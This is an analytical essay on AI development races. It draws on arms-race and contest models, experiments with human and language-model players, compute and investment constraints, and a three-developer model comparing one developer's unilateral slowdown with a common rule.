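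One way to judge whether attack or defense has the advantage is to ask how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If 60 cents is enough, both sides can feel safe with modest spending. If it takes $1.20, each side's effort to catch up leaves the other further short of what it needs. In Richardson's model, with fatigue set to 1, these amounts correspond to reaction coefficients of 0.6 and 1.2, and spending settles at a stable level only in the first case.

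The other condition is whether weapons for attack differ from weapons for defence, which determines what a state can learn from its rival's purchases. Fortresses cannot be used to invade a neighbour, so a government that builds them and few mobile forces shows that it probably does not intend to attack. If the same weapons serve both purposes, peaceful and aggressive governments buy the same things.

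| | Defensive arms look different | Defensive arms look the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence has the advantage** | Safest case: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone | States may alarm each other, but can afford to feel secure |
| **Attack has the advantage** | Peaceful states can identify each other, but an aggressor is dangerous | Most dangerous case: each state has reason to arm and to strike early |

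Beliefs about the advantage matter as much as the facts. Before 1914, European general staffs believed that attacking would win a war quickly, and they planned accordingly. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong, but only after the war had begun.

A restraint on this kind of race has to make defence easier or intentions clearer. A ban on one type of weapon works only if that type is mainly useful for attack. AI that finds flaws in software is a hard case because it helps both defenders, who patch the flaws, and attackers, who exploit them. Inspectors who confirmed that a state had such a system would learn little about how the state meant to use it. Giving defenders access first might help more, by shifting the advantage towards defence.

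Jervis's argument fits armies better than companies. A company racing for customers may not fear its rival, and proof of the rival's peaceful intentions would give it no reason to slow down.

### Contests and patent races

Economists model races for a prize as contests. In the simplest version, usually credited to Gordon Tullock, each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as if the money bought lottery tickets. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100. In equilibrium each spends 25, because one more unit of spending would raise a company's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth about as much as the unit costs.

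With *n* equal rivals, total spending is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize. Adding rivals therefore makes the contest more wasteful overall, even though each one spends less. Two rivals together spend half the prize, four spend three quarters and ten spend nine tenths. Each of the ten spends only 9% of the prize but expects to gain only 1% after costs.

If the two companies both cut their spending to 12.5, their chances would stay at one half and each would be 12.5 better off. But either could then raise its spending to about 23 and expect to gain 42 instead of 37.5. As in a prisoner's dilemma, each company would therefore have a reason to break an agreement to spend less.

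A rule can reduce the companies' effort indirectly, by changing what they can win. If the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, they compete only for the difference of 20, and each spends 5 instead of 25. A tax that doubles the cost of each unit of effort halves the effort. These figures assume that nothing else restrains the companies and that they care only about the prize.

Patent-race models add time. The more a company spends, the more likely it is to make the discovery in any given month, and the first company to make it takes the patent. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each company invests less when it has more rivals, yet the discovery comes sooner because more companies are looking. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde showed a year later that the effect on each company's investment depends on how it pays for research. If it pays as it goes along and can stop once somebody wins, it invests more when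 it has more rivals.

The gap between competitors also matters. In some patent-race models, a company that falls slightly behind and cannot leap ahead gives up because the leader can always outspend it, and the leader can then slow down. In that case, restraining only the leader might revive the race by giving the laggard a reason to re-enter. If laggards can leap ahead, they keep trying, so the leader cannot slow down as much.

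### When the race is run on safety

Competitors in a contest waste money. AI developers may also compete by taking fewer precautions, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each team draws a capability level at random and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent.

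Two further numbers drive the result. One is the range of capability, which shows how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. At a range of 2, the largest possible difference in skill is worth twice as much as abandoning every precaution. The other is enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who succeeds and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With a range of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

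| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk because each team has less to lose by cutting corners. A team that cuts safety improves its chance of winning, but it bears the added danger only when it would have won anyway, which is half the time with two equal teams and a fifth of the time with five. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the equilibrium level of safety is the capability range divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, with a maximum of 1. If five teams have a safety level of 0.4, halving their enmity doubles it to 0.8 and cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent.

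Knowledge raises the risk because the leader can see how close the next team is. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could cut its own to just under 0.2 and win, with almost a 20 per cent chance of success. The second team would prefer this to letting the leader win, which it values at nothing. The leader can deter it only by lowering its own safety to 0.3, which brings a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With a smaller lead, it would have to lower its safety further.

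Adding teams can lower the risk instead of raising it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With a range of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to the ignorant case, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies that release AI systems a few months apart and publish their test scores are closer to full information, and their leads are small. In the 2013 model, that combination is dangerous.

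The result concerns knowledge of who is ahead, so it does not count against checking whether rivals are keeping to agreed precautions. The model includes no agreements, so it cannot show whether such checks would help. Inspectors might confirm that a company has carried out its safety tests without revealing how capable its next AI system is. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy about progress can damage the trust that agreements need. They see more promise in reducing enmity, encouraging teams to merge, and favouring technical approaches that give little reward for taking risks.

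### When regulation helps and when it harms

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled the race over many rounds and asked when a regulator should step in. In each round a developer works safely or unsafely. An unsafe developer avoids the cost of precautions and moves faster, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers earn a little from their products each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Over time they tend to copy whoever is doing better.

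In a short race the final prize outweighs everything else. A prize of 10,000 after 100 rounds is worth 100 a round, compared with 4 a round from products. Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast. Two of them reach the prize in two thirds of the time, so they earn 1.5 times as much per round, provided they avoid a setback. If unsafe developers move *s* times as fast and face a setback with probability *p*, a safe pair does better when

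1 > *s*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

At a speed of 1.5, that means a risk above 33 per cent. But developers will not necessarily choose safety when it would benefit them both. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. Over the two cases, that is three times what a safe developer gets, and it comes faster. Safety therefore spreads by imitation only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 78 per cent at the same speed.

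When the risk of a setback is below 33 per cent, developers race and benefit from it, so a rule that slows them makes them worse off. Above 78 per cent, fear of a setback is enough to make them careful. Between these figures, they race even though all would gain by holding back, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation in this range.

The range of risk over which regulation helps depends on how much faster developers can work by cutting corners. If cutting corners makes a developer 10 per cent faster, regulation helps when the risk of a setback is between 9 and 70 per cent. If it doubles the developer's speed, the range is 50 to 83 per cent. More competitors raise the upper end of the range, because at least one of them is more likely to cut corners and win. When there are many competitors, fear of a setback may not be enough to keep developers working safely at any level of risk.

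In a long race, by contrast, developers care about current income, because a prize a million rounds away is worth only a hundredth of a unit per round. In the paper's example, two safe developers earn 1 each per round. Two unsafe ones earn 2 each if nobody monitors them, or 1.2 on average after allowing for a 40 per cent risk of setback. Yet caution can spread, because many developers start safely and then copy their rival. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should sometimes encourage risk-taking in such a race.

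That conclusion depends on whose losses are counted. Welfare in the model is the developers' average payoff, and in the basic version each setback harms only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues report that the limits for a short race stay the same if the racers share the damage, but the calculation leaves out people outside the race. Suppose a setback also does the public as much harm as the prize is worth. By the same arithmetic, the risk at which safe development becomes better for everyone in a short race falls from 33 to 17 per cent. For technologies that could harm millions of bystanders, the zone where regulation does harm may be very small.

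In the model, a developer caught working unsafely loses that round's income. In a short race this penalty makes no difference, because the chance of being caught appears in neither limit. Taking away the income from all later rounds doesn't help either. A fine based on current sales would be just as ineffective against a company that expects to win something far larger. The regulator has to limit the speed of development or stop the developer from winning the prize.

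Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) argue that the races due to end soonest are the most important to regulate. But nobody knows in advance when an AI race will end. The journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, adds that belief in a race can make it real. Developers who wrongly think the prize is close will behave as they would in a short race, so a regulator has to watch what they expect as well as what they have built.

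### Two experiments

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, released in July 2026, and 340 completed the task. Participants played companies racing in pairs. In every round, each chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The player in front at the end won a bonus worth £2.

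Only a winner could suffer a setback, which took away everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback depended on how often the winner had chosen unsafe development. For a winner who had always chosen it, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The experimenters had preregistered two predictions, and both failed. Players chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time whether they faced a maximum risk of 60 or 90 per cent. Their appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict who would choose unsafe development. The experimenters later added a group facing a maximum risk of 10 per cent, and its players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time.

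The experimental results are far from what the theory predicts. At its main settings, the evolutionary model that accompanies the experiment predicts that 99 per cent of choices will be unsafe when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 98 per cent when it is 60 per cent, and only 2 per cent when it is 90 per cent. People's behaviour did not show this sharp threshold, which is what makes such models attractive to a regulator. The experimenters could match the results only by assuming a great deal of random noise.

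They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The clearest was that players responded to each other. Among players who had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80 per cent higher if their opponent had just chosen unsafely. Even this effect was weaker in an analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, where the increase was about a third and fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

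The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant when the analysis included the player's first move (*p* = 0.048) and not significant without it (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen unsafely, the relationship disappeared or reversed. In simpler versions of the analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development.

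The rules also gave trailing players a reason to gamble that real developers may lack. A loser could not suffer a setback, so an unsafe choice carried no risk for a trailing player who failed to catch up. An AI company in third place, however, can still cause a disaster. Every group also faced the same level of competition, so the experiment could not show how people would behave with less of it.

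In August 2026, a team including some of the same researchers had language models play the same game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 420 sequences of play, 60 from each of seven models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 to 83 per cent across the models.

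| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but did not play like the humans. People showed all eleven of the typical patterns of play found by grouping similar sequences, while both Claude models showed almost exclusively two. The opponent's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but for GPT-5-nano the best predictor was the gap between the players. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was low and in almost none when it was high, which was much closer to the theory than people's play was.

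Changing the description of the company's executive in the instructions from cautious to bold raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested for this. In a detailed check, a different and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. Pham and colleagues treat their results as exploratory. Testing a proposed AI rule on simulated companies calls for caution, because the result may depend on which model plays the companies and how they are described.

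Another 180 races had three, four or five players and used two of the language models. From Armstrong's model and Han's, we would expect more corner-cutting with more players. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent, so neither rate rose steadily. But the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so this is a poor test.

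Neither experiment had a regulator, a treaty or any way for players to talk. Their most useful finding for identifying the kind of race is that people tend to respond to an unsafe move with one of their own. If companies do the same, preventing the first visible breach may be more useful than raising penalties that are already severe.

### From signs to models

Competitors' actions are better evidence of their intentions than their announcements are. A company that intends to race regardless still has reason to say it would stop if others did, because saying so makes it look responsible and doesn't commit it to anything. An offer to accept inspection, or a slowdown that continues while a rival catches up, is harder to fake.

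A race can also show several of these signs at once. Two states may fear attack while their companies compete for a prize, and a rule that eases competition between the companies may do little to reduce the states' fear.

| Observable sign | Model that fits | What a restraint has to change |
|---|---|---|
| A competitor keeps racing after reliable proof that its rival has slowed | Prisoner's dilemma | The gain from racing alone, through a penalty larger than that gain |
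| Competitors offer inspections and slow down once they can check on each other | Stag hunt | Doubt about what the others are doing |
| One side's spending changes after an unexpected change in the other's | Richardson's arms race | The strength of the reaction, or the cost of each side's own effort |
| Spending rises on both sides, but neither responds to surprises from the other | Separate internal growth | Whatever drives spending within each competitor |
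| Rivals fear attack, and the same tools serve for attack and defence | Jervis's security dilemma | The cost of defence, or the ability to read intentions |
| The winner takes nearly everything, and total spending grows as rivals enter | Contest or patent race | The gap between winning and losing, or the price of effort |
| Leads are small and widely known, and skipping precautions saves time | Armstrong and colleagues' safety race | Enmity, the number of teams, or the reward for taking risks |
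| Developers expect a large prize soon and ignore fines on current income | Han and colleagues' short race | The speed of development, or access to the prize |

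## Estimating when money, materials and diminishing returns will slow a race

Richardson's equations combine all the burdens of racing into one number, fatigue. That number helps to show whether those burdens will stop a race, but not which one will do it or in what year. Estimating a date requires looking at what the race uses up. The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 largely used up the German government's money.

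### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany began building a large battle fleet under laws of 1898 and 1900 devised by its navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made every older one obsolete, including Britain's own, and both countries had to start again almost from nothing. A German law of 1908 set a pace of four large warships a year for four years. Britain responded by ordering eight in one year. The table leaves out ships that Britain's dominions and colonies paid for.

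| Budget year | Battleships and battlecruisers ordered by Britain | Ordered by Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912–13 | 4 | 2 |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 |

The ships also became more expensive. Germany's last battleships of the old type cost about 24 million marks each, its first dreadnoughts about 37 million, and those it ordered in 1913 about 50 million. German naval spending rose from about £17 million in 1908 to £22 million in 1911, but only to about £23 million by 1914. British spending kept rising, from £32 million in 1908 to more than £51 million planned for 1914–15.

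Britain paid for its ships partly by raising taxes on large incomes. The German central government left income tax to the states and relied mainly on customs duties, excise and borrowing. Its debt roughly doubled between 1900 and 1910. In 1909 the German parliament rejected an inheritance tax meant to help close the deficit, and the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, resigned. The treasury secretary, Adolf Wermuth, resigned in 1912 because the government was expanding its forces again without a tax to pay for it.

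By then the German army wanted the money too, because its generals expected to fight France and Russia on land. A 1913 law added more than 100,000 men to the army and required a special levy on wealth of about a billion marks. Naval spending fell from about 55 per cent of army spending in 1911 to about a third in 1913.

Finance only partly explains the drop in orders in 1912, since the law of 1908 had already scheduled a fall to two ships a year. Tirpitz wanted to prevent that fall by adding one ship a year for six years, but resistance over money helped cut the six extra ships to three.

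Negotiation contributed less to slowing the race. When the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912, the Germans wanted a promise of British neutrality in a European war, which Britain would not give. A month later Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy, announced that Britain would keep 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany and build two for every one that Germany added to its programme. If Britain had 16 and Germany 10, three extra German ships would make it 22 to 13, increasing Britain's lead from six ships to nine. Churchill also proposed a year in which neither country built anything, but Germany declined. In 1913 Tirpitz indicated that he could accept a ratio of about 16 to 10. The two governments never signed a naval agreement, though the talks gave the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, an argument for a smaller programme.

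The easing of the naval race did not make Europe safer. The combined defence spending of the continental alliances that Richardson studied was still accelerating in 1913, and the alliances went to war in 1914.

### Calculating the date

The German case suggests a method. Find the input whose use is growing fastest compared with its supply, then work out when the racers will need more of it than they can get. Suppose they now use a share *s* of the supply. Their use multiplies by *g* each year, the supply multiplies by *h*, and the largest share they could ever take is *m*. They reach that ceiling after

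*t* = ln(*m*/*s*) / ln(*g*/*h*)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If *g* is no larger than *h*, they never reach it.

For AI, compute is a good candidate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Suppose the two companies started at 20 per cent and could take at most 80 per cent, because other businesses need chips too. Then *t* is ln(4)/ln(4/3), or 4.8 years, which gives late 2030.

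More recent figures suggest that the slowdown could come sooner. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the world's total will eventually grow at the same rate. You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that chips have become about 30 per cent better value each year, so Anthropic's fourfold growth in spending could buy about five times the computing power. But it might also buy less, since the price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026.

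| Yearly growth, Anthropic and OpenAI | Yearly growth, world total | Years from end of 2025 to an 80% share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2.5× | 2.0 | End of 2027 |
| 4× | 2.5× | 2.9 | End of 2028 |
| 4× | 3× | 4.8 | Late 2030 |
| 3× | 2.5× | 7.6 | Mid-2033 |
| 3× | 3× | Never | – |

The dates are very sensitive to the growth rates, so a single forecast year is unreliable. The calculation also treats the two companies as one buyer. Competition from Google, Meta and xAI for the same chips would bring the limit closer, and export controls further restrict the supply to Chinese developers.

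Reaching the limit would not stop AI development. The companies' compute could then grow only as fast as everyone else's, but that rate, 2.5 times a year, is still fast. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop suddenly, because companies can keep adding chips without raising their yearly spending and can continue research with the chips they have.

To keep growing fourfold after that point, the companies would need the whole industry to more than double its investment every year. Even exact doubling, starting from $1 trillion in 2027, would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8 per cent of current world output. Electricity is a similar constraint. OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, close to the average combined output of all power stations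 in the United States. OpenAI's forecast for 2027 implies slower growth, of perhaps 2.5 times a year.

### Investment and power in late 2026

Spending has not slowed so far. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta put more than $210 billion into data centres and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts US business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings at 2.5 per cent of national output, about twice its average for 2009 to 2024.

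But the four companies are running out of spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and in the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. A company with negative cash flow can keep going by borrowing, selling shares or drawing on savings, but lenders and shareholders gain more say over how long the race continues at this speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may cut investment sharply if it fails to bring in revenue. Such cuts would take time because the companies have already committed to future purchases, which total $924 billion at Google alone.

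Fitzgerald expects the four to spend about $1 trillion in 2027, compared with $720–740 billion in 2026. That is growth of about 37 per cent, roughly half the recent rate. If each dollar also bought 30 per cent more computing power, the companies would add about 1.8 times as much as in 2026. If the rest of the industry did the same, the supply of compute would grow more slowly than in any row of the table, and the limit would come sooner.

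Equipment delays can slow developers even when they have enough money. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that such delays will grow with project size. A data centre usually takes one to two years to build, a very large power plant two to three, and an advanced chip factory four to five. Investors want to see what one project earns before they pay for a bigger one, so longer construction means slower growth. By this estimate, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait, and a developer that would have had $1 trillion worth of compute in 2030 on the earlier trend would reach that level around 2035.

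That forecast may prove right, but the slowdown hasn't begun. It assumed that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2 times a year, but OpenAI's president later testified that the company would triple its spending in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth can probably continue until 2030. It considers the most credible exceptions to be a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI automating much of its own development. The last of these could push growth above the trend.

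### Capability has not slowed either

Even when investment is growing, a race can slow through diminishing returns, when each extra unit of effort brings a smaller improvement. The best-known test for this in AI comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person would take. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes to complete a two-hour task.

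An AI model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew 3.3-fold each year, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth each year, and the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours. If that pace continues, models will reach tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours) in about September 2027.

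A slowdown in compute could still break this trend. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that horizons grow in proportion to compute. Using OpenAI's own compute projections, they find that month-long tasks at 80 per cent reliability would arrive seven years later than a simple continuation of the trend suggests. Their model assumes that software cannot keep improving itself without more chips. It does not easily explain the recent acceleration, because sales of computing power have grown at a fairly steady rate since 2024 while the doubling time has nearly halved. Better training methods, or help from AI itself, may explain the difference.

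The trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but found that errors in the human timings could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error of that size would move the September date by about four months.

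The discrepancy is larger when companies measure their own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from the METR trend with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the estimates 33 and 41 times too long at 80 per cent reliability. If the gap stays that size, it amounts to a delay of about a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

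METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. Models do much worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Whether slow adoption is a limit

Some researchers think the important limit lies outside the AI companies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will change too slowly for the effects to keep up. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) sets out an earlier version of the argument and likens AI to electricity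 and the internet.

Slow adoption could also restrain the race. If hospitals, banks and factories take ten years to find uses for AI, the companies building data centres may not earn enough to keep expanding. So far the leading developers have had little trouble finding customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026.

The main reply is that AI research needs very little adoption. A frontier developer can use a new model on its own code the day it finishes training, with no patients, regulator or cautious customer to slow it down. Newsroom America reports that METR found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, which makes the evidence hard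 for outsiders to judge. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that a doubling without a shortage of compute for experiments rules out the strongest claims about such shortages, but he still considers it plausible that compute will hold research back later.

Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can yet do the whole job of research. They had AI agents write papers, which expert reviewers firmly rejected. Partial automation can still weaken the limit, since a company gains from automating coding and testing even if people choose what to study. Faster research could give hospitals and regulators much less time to prepare for each new generation of models, though it would not shorten clinical trials.

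### Unaffordable or dangerous

Limits of cost and supply take effect when racers can no longer afford what they need, and a race can become dangerous long before that. Claude Mythos's discovery of software flaws and the hacking by OpenAI's agents both happened while investment was at record levels. Neither event depended on customer adoption, which is slow. In the compute example, the limit arrives between the end of 2027 and 2033, if it arrives at all. If METR's trend continues, models would be completing month-long software tasks before the end of 2027.

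The financial limit on a race can also rise as the technology becomes more dangerous. An AI model that can do more of a programmer's work brings in more money for chips, and the same skills may make it better at breaking into computers. German battleships brought in no money, so each one used up more of the navy's budget.

Even when the money runs out, companies will still have the models they have already trained, and running a model costs far less than developing one. A developer short of cash might also cut safety work before work that brings in revenue. Anyone counting on cost to restrain a race therefore has to estimate when the race will become dangerous as well as when it will become unaffordable. If the danger comes first, the racers will have to choose to slow down, or someone will have to make them, before the money runs out.

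## What one competitor achieves by slowing down alone

A company that fears the race is becoming dangerous can slow down without waiting for an agreement or a law, but it slows only itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much that achieves, using a model of three AI developers to compare restraint by one with a common rule for all three.

### How the model works

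Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, follows the developers through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its compute between serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. At full speed, 50 per cent goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and the rest to customers, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

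A developer that halves the share of its compute spent on research, from 50 to 25 per cent, finishes only about four months later. The delay is short because quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, each developer's total compute doubles every six months, and more capable AI makes research more productive.

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe here means a disastrous failure or a loss of human control over AI. The hazard is

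(*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*).

*h* is the danger of having AI of a given capability in use. *k* × speed is the danger of training more capable AI whose properties nobody yet knows. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. A year of safety research at the 5 per cent share adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

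A developer that slows down spends more months exposed to danger at each level, but it reaches each level knowing more about safety. With Gan's numbers, the added knowledge outweighs the longer exposure.

If *H* is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed *H* is 1.39, so the probability is 75 per cent. Three quarters of *H* comes in the second half of the climb in capability, and at full speed that half takes only about three months.

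### Why each developer counts only part of the danger

A catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three. Suppose one of them speeds up and lowers everyone's chance of survival by 3 per cent. All three lose 3 per cent of their expected earnings, but the developer making the decision counts only its own loss, a third of the total. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

The developers also compete for commercial leadership, a prize worth half of the industry's final value. Arriving early improves the odds of winning it. A developer a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

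Consider a developer deciding whether to take one more month. Waiting costs it 0.25 per cent of its expected value because the money comes later, and another 2.5 per cent because its chance of the prize falls, or 2.75 per cent altogether. But its delay removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove. It will wait only if a month's delay by everyone would cut *H* by at least three times 2.75 per cent, or about 0.083. For *n* developers the threshold is

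*nr* + *κ*(*n* − 1)*π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.0025), *κ* measures how much a month's lead matters (0.075) and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). Under a common rule nobody loses ground by waiting, so the threshold is just *r*, which is 33 times lower.

### What the model finds

The table gives the results. The times of 16 and 20 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

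| Situation | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| All three race, with 25% of compute on safety | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% |
| One slows down alone | 0.06%; rivals 35% | 69 months; rivals 20 | 57% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
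| Common rule, with 25% of compute on safety | – | – | 4.1% |

The common rule is close to a halt, but the developers still finish in under six years because Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months. By the end, 0.06 per cent of the stock provides more than three times as much computing power as half the stock did at the start. If money or electricity ran short, the developers would take longer.

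When one developer slows to that pace alone, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule achieves. Most of this fall comes from the developer's own restraint, since the probability would be about 61 per cent if its rivals carried on exactly as before. The rivals also slow a little, because each now has about an even chance of the prize and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. With milder restraint, one developer's share of the joint reduction is only slightly larger, at 30 per cent. The probability is 68 per cent if one developer cuts its research to 10 per cent, and 52 per cent if all three do.

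By Gan's formulas, a developer that slows down alone reduces its own expected value by about a fifth. Its chance of surviving the takeoff period rises from 25 to 43 per cent, but its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1 per cent. Each rival's expected value more than doubles. Under the common rule, the expected value of each of the three companies would more than triple. A company that cared only about its own returns would therefore support the common rule but refuse to slow down first.

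Devoting more compute to safety helps less than it seems to. Five times as much safety compute produces knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast, and developers race harder because haste is now less dangerous. They use every chip not reserved for safety, leaving none for customers, which no real company could afford. Gan concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, would not slow the race.

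### How the results change with the inputs

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. Several are judgements, including the 18 months and the 75 per cent, which come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Changed input | Catastrophe when racing | Catastrophe under a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 5.8% |
| Risk at full speed is 25% | 25% | 3.8% |
| Two developers | 53% | 5.8% |
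| Four or five developers | 81% | 5.8% |
| Prize is a quarter of the industry's value | 49% | 5.8% |
| Safety research is 25% more productive | 66% | 4.9% |
| Safety research is 25% less productive | 89% | 7.4% |

The common rule is much safer in every row, but its advantage varies from 21 to 82 percentage points. The model doesn't fit when the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, because so small a danger wouldn't keep developers at a 50 per cent research share even if they gained nothing by being first. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, below that threshold. Gan argues that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, but someone who disagrees can't rely on these results.

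The risk also depends on why the developers race. If the prize no longer depended on arriving early, the risk would fall to 12 per cent. If developers still competed for the prize but each counted all the hazard from its own research, it would fall to 33 per cent. Publishing all research findings immediately would remove both problems, since nobody could get ahead, and Gan finds that developers would then slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals could read whatever they did publish.

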